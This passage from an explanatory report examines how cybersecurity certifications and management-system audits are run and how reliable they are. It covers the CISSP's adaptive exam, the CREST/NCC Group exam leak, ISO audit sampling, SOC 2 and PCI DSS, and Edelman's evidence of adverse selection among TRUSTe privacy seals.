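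The CISSP reduces measurement error through computerised adaptive testing. ISC2's *CISSP Computerized Adaptive Testing* explains that the first question is well below the passing standard. After each answer, the computer re-estimates the candidate's ability and picks a question the candidate has about a 50% chance of getting right, while keeping to the domain weights. Very easy and very hard questions reveal little about a candidate's ability, so the adaptive exam needs only 100 to 150 questions, where the old fixed exam needed 250.

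Nearly everyone therefore gets about half the questions right. Two candidates with the same number of correct answers can get different results, because one answered harder questions. Candidates cannot go back and change an answer, because it has already affected which questions they see next.

The exam can end in three ways:

1. After at least 100 questions, the computer is 95% confident that the candidate's ability is above or below the passing standard.
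2. The candidate reaches 150 questions without such a clear result. The final estimate then decides, however narrow the margin.
3. Three hours run out. The candidate passes only if the estimate stayed above the standard throughout the last 75 scored questions, and fails automatically after answering fewer than 75.

The 95% figure therefore does not apply to the most doubtful cases, the candidates who reach the end of the exam without a clear result. For them, a small difference in the estimate decides whether they pass. ISC2's bulletin explains these rules in detail but gives neither the exam's reliability nor its standard error, so employers cannot work out how often the exam passes or fails the wrong people.

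A candidate can also pass without being competent in all eight domains, because a high score in one can make up for a low score in another. ISC2 gives no one a numerical score, and only candidates who fail learn how they did in each domain. Withholding scores at least keeps employers from using them to rank holders, which the exam was not designed for.

### Experience and endorsement

To become a CISSP, a candidate must pass the exam and have five years of full-time experience, paid or unpaid, or its part-time equivalent, in at least two of the CISSP domains. A relevant degree or another approved credential can replace one of those years. People who pass without the experience become Associates of ISC2 and have six years to gain it.

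Candidates have nine months after the exam to apply, and another ISC2-certified professional must endorse the application. The endorser confirms that the candidate's claims about experience are true to the best of their knowledge and that the candidate is in good standing in the industry. If the candidate does not know anyone suitable, ISC2 can endorse the application.

This is a fairly light check. A colleague who has worked with the candidate for years can vouch for a lot, but an acquaintance may know little beyond what is on the form. ISC2 also asks for further evidence on some randomly selected applications, but its bulletin does not state how many. Five years in a job shows only that an employer kept the candidate on.

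### What ISO/IEC 17024 requires

In March 2026, ISO published the third edition of ISO/IEC 17024, the standard under which the CISSP is accredited, replacing the 2012 version (ISO, 2026). The standard defines competence as the "ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results".

The detailed draft from ISO (2025) would require a certification body to base its scheme on an analysis of the job and to involve subject experts. The body would also have to represent interested parties fairly when developing the scheme, without letting any one interest dominate. These parties can include employers and consumers as well as certified people, so a body that consults mainly its own members would need another way to hear from employers and consumers. Different versions of an exam would have to be comparable in content and difficulty, and the body would have to keep checking that its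 exams are fair, valid and reliable.

ISC2 and ISACA sell training alongside their exams, a combination the draft treats as a threat to impartiality but does not ban. A certification body must keep its certification work independent of the training, must not suggest that taking its courses makes certification easier, and cannot require its own course when an equivalent exists. The people who decide whether to certify a candidate must not have trained or examined that candidate.

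The ANSI National Accreditation Board checks ISC2's compliance and reviews all nine of its certifications every five years. It last renewed them in 2024, and the next renewal is due in 2029, according to ISC2.

These requirements rule out much careless practice. But the draft defines validity as evidence that an assessment measures what the scheme intends it to measure, and a body can meet that definition by showing that its questions match the tasks in its job analysis. It does not have to show predictive validity, meaning that people who pass go on to do better work.

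The National Academies describe certification as resting on a study of the factors that predict success in a job, but ISC2 surveys holders about which tasks they consider important and how often they do them. Suppose every analyst reviews access permissions each week. Holders will correctly rate that task highly, but the best analysts may stand out because they notice odd details that are not on any list of tasks. To learn whether an exam predicts success, a researcher would have to compare its results with later job performance, as some of the studies in a later section do.

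### Practical exams

Exams can narrow the gap between knowledge and performance by having candidates do the work. Penetration testers, for example, carry out authorised attacks to find weaknesses before criminals do, so a candidate for that credential can be given a network and told to break into it. The draft of ISO/IEC 17024 allows practical exams like this one, as well as written, oral and observational exams.

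Practical exams are closer to the job, but they sample less of it. In a few hours, a candidate can answer a hundred short questions or attack perhaps a handful of machines. If one of those machines runs software the candidate knows well, the result may be misleading. Under a standard formula for test length, cutting an exam with a reliability of 0.9 to a quarter of its length, with questions of the same quality, lowers its reliability to about 0.69. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 marks, the standard error rises from 3.2 to 5.5 marks. A practical task usually reveals more than a multiple-choice question does, so the real loss may be smaller, but a certification body would need to measure it.

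They also cost more to run, because somebody has to build the systems, maintain them and replace them as technology changes. Where human examiners score the work, the draft requires the certification body to monitor whether their judgements are reliable and fair. Because there are fewer tasks, each leaked task does more damage. ISACA has retired one practical exam, the CSX Practitioner.

### Outdated content

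Cybersecurity exams can fall behind the work they test even when the certifying body follows its procedures. ISC2 usually repeats each job task analysis every three years, and says each of the three steps in an analysis takes six to nine months. If the steps run one after another, the earliest advice will be about two years old when the new exam outline is ready.

The current CISSP outline took effect on 15 April 2024 and replaced one from May 2021, according to ISC2's *Changes to CISSP Exam Weighting* (2023). On the usual three-year cycle, the next would take effect in 2027. ISC2 has left other outlines unchanged for longer. In 2025 it updated those for its advanced credentials in architecture, engineering and management, and acknowledged that it had not done so "in several years".

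AI is a good test of this cycle because it has changed security work so quickly. In August 2026 ISC2 (2026) described a revised exam for its entry-level credential, Certified in Cybersecurity, with basic AI topics throughout the outline. New staff are now expected to identify AI assets and recognise automated threats. Axios' *New credential aims to measure AI security skills* (2026) reported that the developers of a separate AI security credential were still recruiting volunteers to define what it should cover, and hoped to hold a first trial in early 2027.

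An exam can include new questions even when its outline is old. Between job analyses, ISC2 surveys its members about new tools and methods, and question writers can add a question about a recent attack under an existing heading. Much of the field also changes slowly. For example, the reasons for limiting each employee's access to data are much the same as they were twenty years ago. The risk of an outdated exam is greater for newer kinds of work that have no heading of their own.

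### Leaked questions and the CREST affair

A leaked question no longer separates people who understand the subject from people who have seen the answer, so certification bodies put a lot of effort into security. CISSP candidates take the exam at a test centre, where they show two forms of identification, have their palm veins scanned where the law allows it, leave their belongings outside and sign a non-disclosure agreement. ISC2 can analyse the results for signs of cheating and cancel them later. Adaptive testing also helps because candidates see different questions.

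These precautions work less well when candidates describe the exam to colleagues afterwards. That problem became public in Britain in August 2020, when someone posted hundreds of files on GitHub and Dropbox, many marked with the name of NCC Group, a large security company. Some concerned exams run by CREST, a British non-profit that certifies penetration testers and approves the companies they work for. NCC Group was a member of CREST.

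Computing's *NCC Group's internal training data* reported that one of the files described a "clone of the app exam so u can pass 1st time". CREST first said the leak did not affect the integrity of its current exams. After a second set of files appeared, it suspended its infrastructure and web application testing exams for up to a month while it reviewed them, The Register's *CREST cancels two UK infosec accreditation exams* (2020) reported.

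CREST appointed an investigator from outside the security industry, who interviewed 22 people. In May 2021 CREST announced that the investigator's report was confidential, to protect people who had given information. The Register's *We'd love to report on the outcome of the CREST exam cheatsheet* (2021) reported concerns in the industry that CREST was burying the scandal.

CREST published a statement and a report of its own that August. *CREST Concludes Investigation and Responds to NCC Group Exam Leak Scandal* (Muncaster, 2021) gives the main findings. Of about 400 files, 25 contained material of concern, including "brain dumps" that candidates had written down after their exams. On two occasions between 2012 and 2014, NCC Group employees and candidates had broken CREST's code of conduct and non-disclosure agreements. CREST held the company "vicariously responsible" as their employer and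 imposed new security and process requirements, but decided the case did not meet its threshold for expulsion.

NCC Group (2021) accepted the requirements and stressed that the investigation had found no evidence that the company knew of or condoned the activity, or that any of its candidates had gained an unfair advantage. The second finding is only partly reassuring. According to PortSwigger's *CREST investigation holds NCC Group responsible amid cheating scandal* (2021), CREST had seen no anomalies suggesting that candidates had used the material, but a few coached candidates who were already fairly strong might not produce a visible anomaly. The inquiry also began at least six years after the events, and nobody ever established who posted the files.

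CREST's structure made sceptics harder to convince. Its chair was a director at NCC Group, though he withdrew from the investigation. The panel that considered the investigator's findings was elected by CREST's member companies, which were NCC Group's peers and competitors. CREST's president, Ian Glover, replied that all members paid the same fee, so a large company had no extra financial influence, and called the response "entirely proportionate". The security consultant Brian Honan told Muncaster that the industry lacked accountability for individuals, companies and certification bodies.

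The affair also showed that a candidate's employer may benefit from a leak, because a consultancy that sells the services of certified testers gains when its staff pass. CREST responded in part by asking member companies to make declarations about their training material.

### Language models that pass exams

Language models pose a different problem because they can pass some professional exams. OpenAI's GPT-4 passed a simulated US bar exam in 2023, and by the end of 2025 several models had passed mock versions of all three levels of the Chartered Financial Analyst exams, which take most investment professionals years to complete. Language models are well suited to multiple-choice exams on widely published bodies of knowledge, such as those in security and privacy.

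The exams may still be good tests of people. Someone who can answer a hundred varied questions about security has usually spent years around the subject, so their score is partly evidence of that experience. A model's score doesn't imply any such experience. Some models are very capable at practical security work, but an employer has to give them the work to find that out.

For human candidates, the immediate danger is cheating with AI. Candidates can make little use of a model at a test centre that locks away their phones. An exam taken at home is harder to protect, but ISO's draft permits remote supervision, even by an automated system, if the certification body can still meet the security requirements. The draft's new rules on AI cover the body's own use of it. A body that uses AI anywhere in the certification process must have subject experts validate the results, maintain human oversight,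 and show that its use of AI is valid, reliable and fair.

The value of the credential may change more slowly. If staff can look up a competent answer to most exam questions in seconds, employers have less reason to pay for recall and more reason to care whether someone can tell when an answer is wrong. An exam can test that with different questions, but the job task analysis has to identify the change first.

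### Renewal by hours of learning

A CISSP lasts three years. To renew it, the holder must earn 120 continuing professional education (CPE) credits and pay an annual fee ($135 in 2024). Courses, conferences, webinars and volunteering to write exam questions all count. That averages 40 credits a year, but a handbook from ISC2 (2024) describes this annual minimum as only a suggestion for fully certified members, who can leave most of the work until the final year.

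ISACA also requires 120 hours over three years. From January 2027, at least 90 must relate to the exam's content, and up to 30 can go to other professional development such as leadership or mentoring, according to ISACA's *CPE Policy Changes for 2027*.

Such credits show that somebody spent time on the subject, which has some value in a field that changes quickly, but they don't show what the person learned. ISO's draft requires recertification to confirm that the holder is still competent. A certification body must consider several methods, including a new exam, structured interviews and evidence of satisfactory work, and it can't rely on the holder's declaration alone. It can still choose professional development over another exam, as the CISSP's certification body has done.

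Only people who lose the credential have to take the exam again. Holders who fall behind on credits or fees have a 90-day grace period, after which ISC2 can keep them suspended for up to two years before terminating their membership. Those who keep up can go on renewing, so someone ISC2 admitted without an exam in the early 1990s could in principle still be a CISSP today.

### Complaints and withdrawals

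Certification bodies can also withdraw a credential for misconduct. All ISC2 members must support a code of ethics with four "canons":

1. Protect society, the common good, public trust and infrastructure.
2. Act honourably, honestly, justly, responsibly and legally.
3. Provide diligent and competent service to principals, meaning employers, clients and others for whom the member acts.
4. Advance and protect the profession.

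According to ISC2, a member who knowingly breaks the code faces a peer review panel, which can lead to revocation. Members who see another member break the code must use the complaints procedure, and not doing so may be a breach.

Anyone can complain under the first two canons, but only employers and other principals can complain under the third, and only other certificate holders under the fourth, according to Infosec Institute's *The ISC2 code of ethics*. If a consultant's careless work exposes a hospital's patient records, the hospital can complain that the service was incompetent, but a patient would have to argue that the consultant had failed to protect society or had acted dishonestly.

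A professional conduct committee helps ISC2 review allegations. ISC2 lists seven committee members, all CISSPs, who know the work but are also judging fellow members of the association. ISC2 had 270,764 members and associates at the end of 2025, so it depends on outside reports of misconduct. An employer who has quietly dismissed a dishonest analyst may see little benefit in reporting the analyst to ISC2.

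The review of the year in ISC2's annual report gives the number of scholarships, webinars and volunteer hours, but not the number of complaints or revocations. In 2025, ISACA announced on its support page *What happens if I have an emergency or personal hardship* that people who had not met that year's renewal requirements by 16 July had lost their status. ISACA did not say in the notice how many people this affected, and missing a payment or deadline is not misconduct. CREST's *Code of Conduct Exam Candidates* (2024) contains rules on sanctions and complaints but no record of cases.

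ISO's draft requires certification bodies to have procedures for complaints and withdrawals, and to confirm on request whether a named person holds a valid certification. But its list of information they must publish does not include how many credentials they withdraw, or why. Without that information, few withdrawals could mean that members behave well or that complaints rarely lead to action.

Some bodies disclose more. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), which awards the Certified Internal Auditor credential, publishes short accounts of disciplinary cases without names. The IIA's *Anonymized Ethics Cases* (2026) describes five from the first half of 2026, three of which ended in expulsion. One expelled member had sold the institute's training materials without a licence. Another, a board member, faced criminal charges after an investigation into suspected misappropriation of funds.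 The third had photographed the exam with a handheld device, and the test centre recorded this on video. The IIA does not say how many complaints it received, so the cases cannot show how common misconduct is, but members can see what conduct will lose them the credential.

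## How a certification audit is carried out and who checks the auditor

An auditor certifying a company's procedures compares what the company has written down with what its records show and its staff describe, and looks for places where any of these departs from the standard the company is being certified against. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the international standard for bodies that certify management systems, sets the rules for this work. IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9* (2021), a set of slides from an American accreditation body, summarises the process from application to renewal.

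A hypothetical furniture maker has 125 staff on one site. A large retailer will buy its chairs only if the maker is certified to ISO 9001, so it applies to a certification body.

### Application and scope

The company first states which sites and activities it wants the certificate to cover. It also describes its processes and legal obligations, lists any work it outsources, and discloses whether a consultant helped build its management system. The certification body needs to know about the consultant because auditors should not assess a system they advised on. The certification body can decline the application but must give its reasons.

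If the certification body accepts the application, it plans a three-year audit cycle. The cycle starts with a two-stage initial audit, followed by smaller surveillance audits in the first and second years and a recertification audit in the third, before the certificate expires.

### How many days the auditors spend

For ISO 9001, the length of the audit depends mainly on the number of staff. The current figures come from IAF's *Determination of Audit Time of Quality, Environmental, and Occupational Health & Safety* (2023). According to UKAS (2026), the IAF's successor has since reissued the document under its own name with no substantive change. These are some of the figures for an initial audit:

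| Effective number of staff | Audit days |
|---|---|
| 1–5 | 1.5 |
| 26–45 | 4 |
| 86–125 | 7 |
| 426–625 | 11 |
| 8,501–10,700 | 22 |

A company with 10,000 staff is 80 times the size of the furniture maker but gets only about three times as many days.

An audit day is normally eight hours of one auditor's time, so two auditors could finish a seven-day audit in half a week. The calculation for the furniture maker goes as follows:

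1. The table gives 7 days for 125 staff. Furniture counts as medium risk, which calls for no adjustment. Food or aircraft parts would need more time, and office services might need less.
2. The certification body can cut the time for reasons such as a high level of automation or a mature management system, but by no more than 30%. The minimum here is 4.9 days, or 5 after rounding to the nearest half day.
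3. Auditors should normally spend at least 80% of the time on the audit itself rather than on planning and writing the report. With no reduction, that is 5.6 of the 7 days.
4. Surveillance takes about a third of the initial time each year, or 2.5 days after rounding.
5. Recertification takes about two-thirds of what a new initial audit would need. If the company has not changed, that is 4.5 days.

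Certification bodies have some discretion over the "effective" number of staff. They count part-time workers as fractions and may reduce the number when many people do repetitive work. European Accreditation's *Question 37.11 Audit time determination* describes a client with 240 staff whose certification body counted only 98, on the grounds that 140 factory workers did repetitive tasks. That reduces the audit time in the table from 9 days to 7. The 30% limit applies to the days in the table, not the headcount, so a further reduction could shorten the audit to 5 days. IAF requires certification bodies to document headcount reductions and apply them consistently, but sets no numerical limit.

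Bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 27001 follow the same general process and the additional rules in ISO/IEC 27006-1 (ISO, 2024). These rules include a separate method for calculating audit time and provisions for organisations with few or no physical sites. ISO/IEC 42006 sets similar rules for bodies that certify AI management systems.

### The document review and the site visit

In stage 1, the auditors read the company's documented procedures and judge whether it is ready for stage 2, the full audit. They check that it understands the standard and is carrying out internal audits and management reviews. If they find serious gaps, the company can fix them before stage 2, which the certification body may postpone.

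In stage 2, auditors visit the site to check whether the company follows its procedures and whether those procedures work. The company knows the dates in advance and can object to a particular auditor for a valid reason. The auditors interview staff, watch work in progress and read records, usually accompanied by a guide from the company. ERM CVS, a certification body, says it is likely to review records such as risk assessments, monitoring data and work permits in detail. It mostly interviews the managers who run day-to-day operations, but it also interviews senior managers.

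At the furniture maker, an auditor might pick a finished batch of chairs and trace it backwards. The auditor would check who tested the batch's strength, whether the testing machine was calibrated, and whether the wood came from an approved supplier, but would not normally test the chairs.

If the factory runs several shifts, the auditors have to visit at least one. They can skip the others if they document why, so they may not see the night shift.

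### What a sample can miss

Auditors cannot read every record, so they check a sample. Suppose 5% of the furniture maker's test records are faulty and an auditor draws 20 at random from a large file. The chance that all 20 are sound, and the auditor sees nothing wrong, is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%.

| Share of records that are faulty | Chance of seeing no fault in 20 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 82% |
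| 5% | 36% |
| 10% | 12% |
| 20% | 1% |

An auditor who samples 20 records will therefore probably notice if staff widely ignore a procedure, but could easily miss occasional lapses. If 5% of records were faulty, the auditor would need to check 59 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one fault. At 15 minutes each, checking this one type of record would take almost two of the 5.6 days.

Repeated audits make faults more likely to be found. If auditors drew 20 new records from the same set at each of three annual audits, and 5% of the records were faulty each time, the chance of finding no faulty record in any audit would fall to about 5%. But surveillance audits need not cover the whole system, so the auditors may not return to that set of records.

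These figures assume random selection, but auditors often choose records by judgement. A good auditor may do better than chance by checking new employees' work or products that customers have complained about. If 20% of those records are faulty, a sample of 20 will almost certainly include a faulty one. If the auditor instead accepts whatever files the guide brings, the sample may show only the company's best work. According to IAS, the audit report must include a disclaimer that the auditors worked from a sample.

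### Faults, corrections and the certificate

Suppose the auditor finds that 2 of the 20 records lack the supervisor's signature that the company's procedure requires. The auditor records a nonconformity, citing the requirement and the evidence, and discusses it with the company to confirm the facts. The auditor must not suggest the cause or the solution, since that would be close to consultancy.

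The company then has to correct the immediate fault, perhaps by retesting the two batches, and find and remove the cause. If the supervisor was on holiday and nobody else had authority to sign, the company might appoint a deputy.

A minor nonconformity like this one does not prevent certification if the certification body accepts the company's plan for dealing with it. A major one, such as a factory no longer testing its chairs at all, casts doubt on whether the system can achieve its intended results. The company has to resolve it before it can be certified. If the certification body cannot verify the correction within six months of the end of stage 2, it has to repeat stage 2 before recommending certification.

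Someone who did not take part in the audit makes the final decision. The certificate names the company, the standard, the sites and activities it covers, and its expiry date. The retailer does not automatically see the audit report. Under PAB's *Assessment Checklist for ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 + ISO/IEC 17021-3:2017* (2021), which the Philippine accreditation body uses to assess certification bodies, most information about a client is confidential. The retailer can ask the certification body whether the certificate is valid and what it covers, but not how many nonconformities the auditors found. The company must not put the certification mark on its chairs, because the certificate does not cover them.

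### Surveillance and renewal

The first surveillance audit takes place within 12 months of the certification decision. Auditors always review the company's internal audits, complaint handling and response to earlier nonconformities, and they sample other parts of the system. If the team leader's conclusion is positive and there are no major findings, the certificate can continue without a decision by anyone else.

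Certification bodies can also visit at short notice or unannounced, for example to investigate a complaint, but they must tell clients beforehand under what conditions they would do this. If a company refuses its surveillance audits or stops meeting the requirements, the certification body must suspend the certificate. A suspension usually lasts no more than six months. If the company has not resolved the problem by then, the certification body withdraws the certificate or reduces its scope.

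At recertification, the auditors review the whole system and its record over the previous cycle. Many companies will also move to a new edition of their standard at their next renewal. According to DNV's *ISO 9001 revision*, certificates to the 2015 edition of ISO 9001 will no longer be valid after 30 September 2029, when a three-year transition to the 2026 edition ends.

### How someone becomes a lead auditor

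A lead auditor runs the audit team and presents its conclusions to the client. Training to become one usually starts with a short course. BSI, the British standards body, sells one on ISO 9001 that lasts five days online or four in a classroom and ends with a two-hour written exam. The course satisfies the training requirement for joining IRCA's register of auditors.

Someone who has passed the exam still needs authorisation from their certification body to lead a certification audit. The body must watch each auditor conduct an audit as part of its first evaluation, then monitor them through a combination of further observation, reviews of their reports, and feedback from clients or the market. PAB also checks that auditors know the technical area they work in, because someone who can audit a furniture factory may not be competent to audit a hospital.

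Auditors are tested on the job, unlike holders of a multiple-choice credential such as the CISSP. But the person judging them usually works for the organisation that needs them to do its audits, and nobody publishes how often candidates fail.

Much of what the courses teach comes from ISO 19011, which gives guidance on internal and external audits of any management system. The fourth edition, *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), lists seven principles: integrity, fair presentation, due professional care, confidentiality, independence, reliance on evidence, and attention to risk. It also covers the behaviour, knowledge and skills auditors need, and gives more guidance on remote auditing than the previous edition. A certification body must meet the requirements in ISO/IEC 17021-1 to be accredited, whereas ISO 19011 only makes recommendations.

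### Who supervises the certification body

An accreditation body starts by reviewing a certification body's documents. PAB, for example, has certification bodies fill in a 59-page checklist that covers each clause of the requirements. The certification body describes its procedure for each clause and points to the evidence, and PAB's assessors mark whether the procedure complies or needs checking on site.

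Many of the questions concern impartiality. A certification body must not offer consultancy on management systems, carry out internal audits for the companies it certifies, or suggest that certification will be easier or cheaper for companies that use a particular consultant. An auditor who has advised a company must wait two years before auditing it. The audited company still pays for the audit, and the next section covers the consequences.

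Accreditation assessors also watch certification audits in progress, a practice called witnessing. They can ask to see how a certification body calculated its audit time, and may require it to show that its average is close to the figures in the table. These checks find problems. UKAS's *IAF MD5*, a 2016 bulletin, reported that certification bodies were applying the audit-time rules inconsistently.

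Auditors know when they are being witnessed, so witnessing can show whether a team is capable of a thorough audit, but not whether it is equally thorough on an ordinary visit. Assessors can attend only a small share of audits and depend heavily on the certification body's own records for the rest. Each audit is also based on only a sample of the audited organization's records.

### Two other designs: SOC 2 and payment cards

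Security buyers often receive other kinds of assurance. SOC 2 reports are common among American software and cloud companies and follow standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Companies that handle payment cards have to meet the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), set by a council that five card companies, including Visa and Mastercard, founded.

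| | ISO/IEC 27001 | SOC 2 | PCI DSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | A certification body, preferably accredited | An independent, licensed accounting firm | A Qualified Security Assessor, together with the assessed company |
| What they test | The system for managing security risks | The company's controls, against the AICPA's criteria | Detailed security requirements for card data |
| What the reader receives | A certificate | A long report with an opinion, the tests and their results | Usually a short attestation, while banks or card companies can get the full report |

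In a SOC 2 examination, the company's managers describe their system and the controls they use to protect it. The criteria always cover security, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. In a Type 1 report, the accountants give an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months. For example, if the company promises to close departing employees' accounts within a day, the accountants might sample 25 leavers and check when each account was closed.

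The Type 2 report lists any failures the auditors found, even if the overall opinion is favourable. A hospital choosing payroll software could learn from it that 3 of the 25 accounts had stayed open for weeks, a detail that an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate would not include. But someone at the hospital has to read the report, which can run to a hundred pages, and decide whether those failures matter. Companies choose their own controls, so two favourable reports may describe different levels of protection. The accounting firm needs a state licence and undergoes peer review by other accountants, but the licence was designed for accounting and does not prove expertise in security.

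The card industry leaves companies less choice. PCI DSS has twelve main requirements, divided into many specific ones, such as keeping security logs for at least a year. For each requirement, the standard lists what the assessor should examine. The card industry's council trains and tests assessors, requires them to requalify every year, and can remove firms that do poor work. Generally, only the largest merchants need a full assessment, and some can use a qualified member of their own staff to do it. Smaller merchants usually complete a self-assessment questionnaire.

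This design tests security measures more directly than an ISO audit does, because an assessor can see whether a setting is on or off. But it covers only card data, so a retailer can pass even if it protects its employees' medical records badly.

### Power's criticism of auditing

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors had come to check systems of control more than the activities those systems were meant to control. He was writing about Britain, where auditing had spread since the 1980s from company accounts to hospitals, universities and environmental management.

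Power argued that large organisations do too much for an outsider to inspect directly, so auditors examine the organisation's own checks instead. To pass, the organisation has to produce records that an auditor can follow, and it may put effort into the records that would otherwise go into the work. Staff may keep the paperwork separate from what they do, a separation called decoupling that later studies of certified firms look for. Or the paperwork may change the work itself, as when a teacher spends less time on anything that leaves no record. In either case, outsiders feel reassured without having learned much about quality. He also observed that when an audit fails to prevent a scandal, people usually respond by demanding more auditing.

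Much of the ISO process fits this description. At every surveillance visit, the auditors review the company's internal audits. The accreditation body reviews the auditors, and other accreditation bodies review the accreditation body, so each check is one step further removed from the chairs themselves.

Practitioners reply that auditors can repeat system checks and customers can afford them. Nobody could test every chair in seven days, and testing a few would tell the retailer little about the batches the factory will make next year. A reliable way of catching weak joints protects customers when no auditor is there. Two auditors can also apply the same requirements to different factories and reach comparable results. For companies with many similar sites, ANSI likewise says that visiting only a sample keeps the audit "practical and economically feasible".

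The reply is convincing about cost, and Power did not deny that direct inspection is expensive. It also corrects an exaggerated version of his argument, since auditors do watch people work and trace individual products. But it depends on the assumption that a company with a good system on paper will usually make good products. An auditor can confirm that the furniture maker tests its chairs and signs the forms, but the retailer wants to know whether those chairs break less often than chairs from uncertified companies. A certification audit does not collect the data needed to make that comparison.

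## What happens when the audited firm chooses and pays the auditor

The furniture maker in the previous section chooses its own certification body, negotiates the fee and can switch to another when its certificate expires. Accreditation rules keep auditors from certifying a system they helped to build, but the auditor still has an interest in keeping the client.

Suppose two certification bodies charge the same fee, but one refuses a tenth of its applicants and the other refuses almost nobody. A company with good records can safely apply to either, but one that doubts its records will prefer the lenient body. The strict body then loses fees, and the lenient body gains the clients who most need a certificate to reassure their customers.

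A poor reputation should eventually hurt the lenient certification body, but only if customers can tell it from a strict one. The retailer buying chairs never sees the audit report. If the chairs break two years later, nobody may think to ask who audited the factory.

### A test on half a million websites

*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) studied this problem in the market for website privacy seals. In the early 2000s many sites displayed a seal from TRUSTe or BBBOnLine to reassure their visitors. TRUSTe's founders included companies that preferred private certification to government regulation. BBBOnLine belonged to the Better Business Bureau, a network of local organisations that handle complaints about businesses. Sites paid up to $7,999 a year for TRUSTe's seal and up to $7,000 for BBBOnLine's.

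Edelman first worked out when a seal is good news. By Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, a seal should raise a visitor's trust in a site only if:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely than untrustworthy ones to have it. A certifier that checks carefully should meet this condition, but one that checks loosely may not, because untrustworthy sites have more to gain from a seal and may be keener to apply. This is adverse selection, and if it is strong enough, a well-informed visitor should trust a site less for having a seal.

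To test this, Edelman measured sites' actual behavior using automated ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board included Edelman. SiteAdvisor's software gave a different email address to every web form it found and counted the messages each address received. It also installed sites' programs on virtual computers and scanned for spyware, and it looked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to other bad sites. Edelman compared these ratings with the certifiers' membership lists for about half a million of the most visited sites, as ranked by a large American internet provider.

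| | TRUSTe seal | No TRUSTe seal |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy sites | 874 | 515,309 |
| Untrustworthy sites | 50 | 13,148 |
| Share untrustworthy | 5.4% | 2.5% |

Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The seal was still associated with lower trustworthiness after Edelman controlled for a site's traffic and its type (.com, .org or other) in probit regressions, which estimate how different factors affect the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Edelman ran the regressions to check whether the difference arose because SiteAdvisor could find more faults in a shop with forms and downloads than in a page of plain text.

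The result also held among sites with email forms or downloads, but the coefficient was about half as large (−0.187, compared with −0.356 in the simplest regression). The kind of site that applied for a seal therefore probably explains part of the difference, but not all of it.

TRUSTe's membership also seems to have got worse over time. None of the 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later ratings, compared with 1.8% of members in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. The 2006 figure is below 5.4% presumably because it includes less visited sites. Edelman suggests that visitors learned slowly, so the early members' good reputation made the seal valuable to worse sites that joined later. But Edelman had no ratings from the earlier years and had to assume that sites had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them.

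BBBOnLine did better than TRUSTe. Only 3 of the 287 sites with its privacy seal, about 1%, were untrustworthy. At the rate for other sites, about seven would have been, but with numbers this small the difference could be due to chance. The seal had no statistically significant effect in any of the regressions, but the results also show no clear sign of the adverse selection that affected TRUSTe.

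TRUSTe and BBBOnLine both took money from the sites they certified, but BBBOnLine checked more, so this way of paying does not always make a certificate worthless. TRUSTe relied mostly on applicants' self-assessments. BBBOnLine required applicants to belong to a local bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and meet about three dozen privacy rules. But its checks were slow and created a backlog. It had issued only 631 privacy certificates when it closed the programme to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had taken part.

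### TRUSTe's reply

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings soon after Edelman posted a first version of the study. It stated that 12% of applicants on average did not earn certification, and that every site it certified had to change its policies, practices or website first. It also described SiteAdvisor as a potentially useful monitoring tool but not an authority on privacy. It argued that SiteAdvisor sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy, while TRUSTe, as an accreditation programme, would err towards trusting them.

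Excessive strictness by SiteAdvisor would not explain the gap, because it would have marked down sites with and without seals alike. A stronger objection is that SiteAdvisor tested conduct that TRUSTe's rules did not cover. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week and keep its seal if its privacy policy allowed this. TRUSTe said the seal meant that a site followed its published policy and gave users notice and choice. Visitors may well have thought it meant the site was safe, much as customers mistake an ISO 9001 certificate for a judgement on a product.

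The changes that TRUSTe required for certification may have improved some bad sites while leaving them worse than average. A comparison of sites at one point in time cannot detect that improvement.

The two sides also argued over four sites that Edelman had named. TRUSTe replied that two of them, Direct Revenue and MaxMoolah, had left the programme, and that a third, FunWebProducts, had never held a seal and had appeared on its membership list because of a database error. It said the fourth, Webhancer, would have to submit its tracking software to a new certification programme.

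Edelman, in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, answered that MaxMoolah had held its seal for more than 13 months. One email address given to the site received 485 messages a week. TRUSTe had apparently also listed FunWebProducts and several near-identical sites in error, at least some of them for 17 months or longer. Even a careful visitor who checked the list would have found them there. Edelman blamed the problem partly on how certifiers are paid, since they receive a fee for each certificate but nothing for rejecting an applicant.

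### How often the bad sites must have applied

In Edelman's data, untrustworthy sites were about 2.2 times as likely as trustworthy ones to have a TRUSTe seal. Of the 13,198 untrustworthy sites, 50 (0.38%) had one, compared with 874 (0.17%) of the 516,183 trustworthy sites. TRUSTe could have rejected 12% of its applicants and still ended up with these members.

To get a seal, a site has to apply and then pass the screening. So:

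ratio of seal rates = ratio of application rates × ratio of pass rates

Suppose TRUSTe passed every good applicant and rejected half the bad ones. The ratio of pass rates is then 0.5, so bad sites must have applied about 4.5 times as often as good ones (2.24 ÷ 0.5). The table shows how much more often they must have applied at other levels of screening.

| Share of bad applicants rejected | How many times as often bad sites must have applied |
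|---|---|
| None | 2.2 |
| Half | 4.5 |
| Three-quarters | 8.9 |
| Nine-tenths | 22 |

TRUSTe's own 12% rejection rate narrows this down. If that rate held for these sites, the 924 with seals came from about 1,050 applicants, of whom TRUSTe rejected 126. If all 126 were bad, TRUSTe caught 72% of the bad applicants, and bad sites applied about 7.9 times as often as good ones. If TRUSTe rejected good and bad sites in the same proportion, its screening did not separate them, and bad sites applied 2.2 times as often. TRUSTe did not say which applicants it had rejected, so the truth could be anywhere between these extremes.

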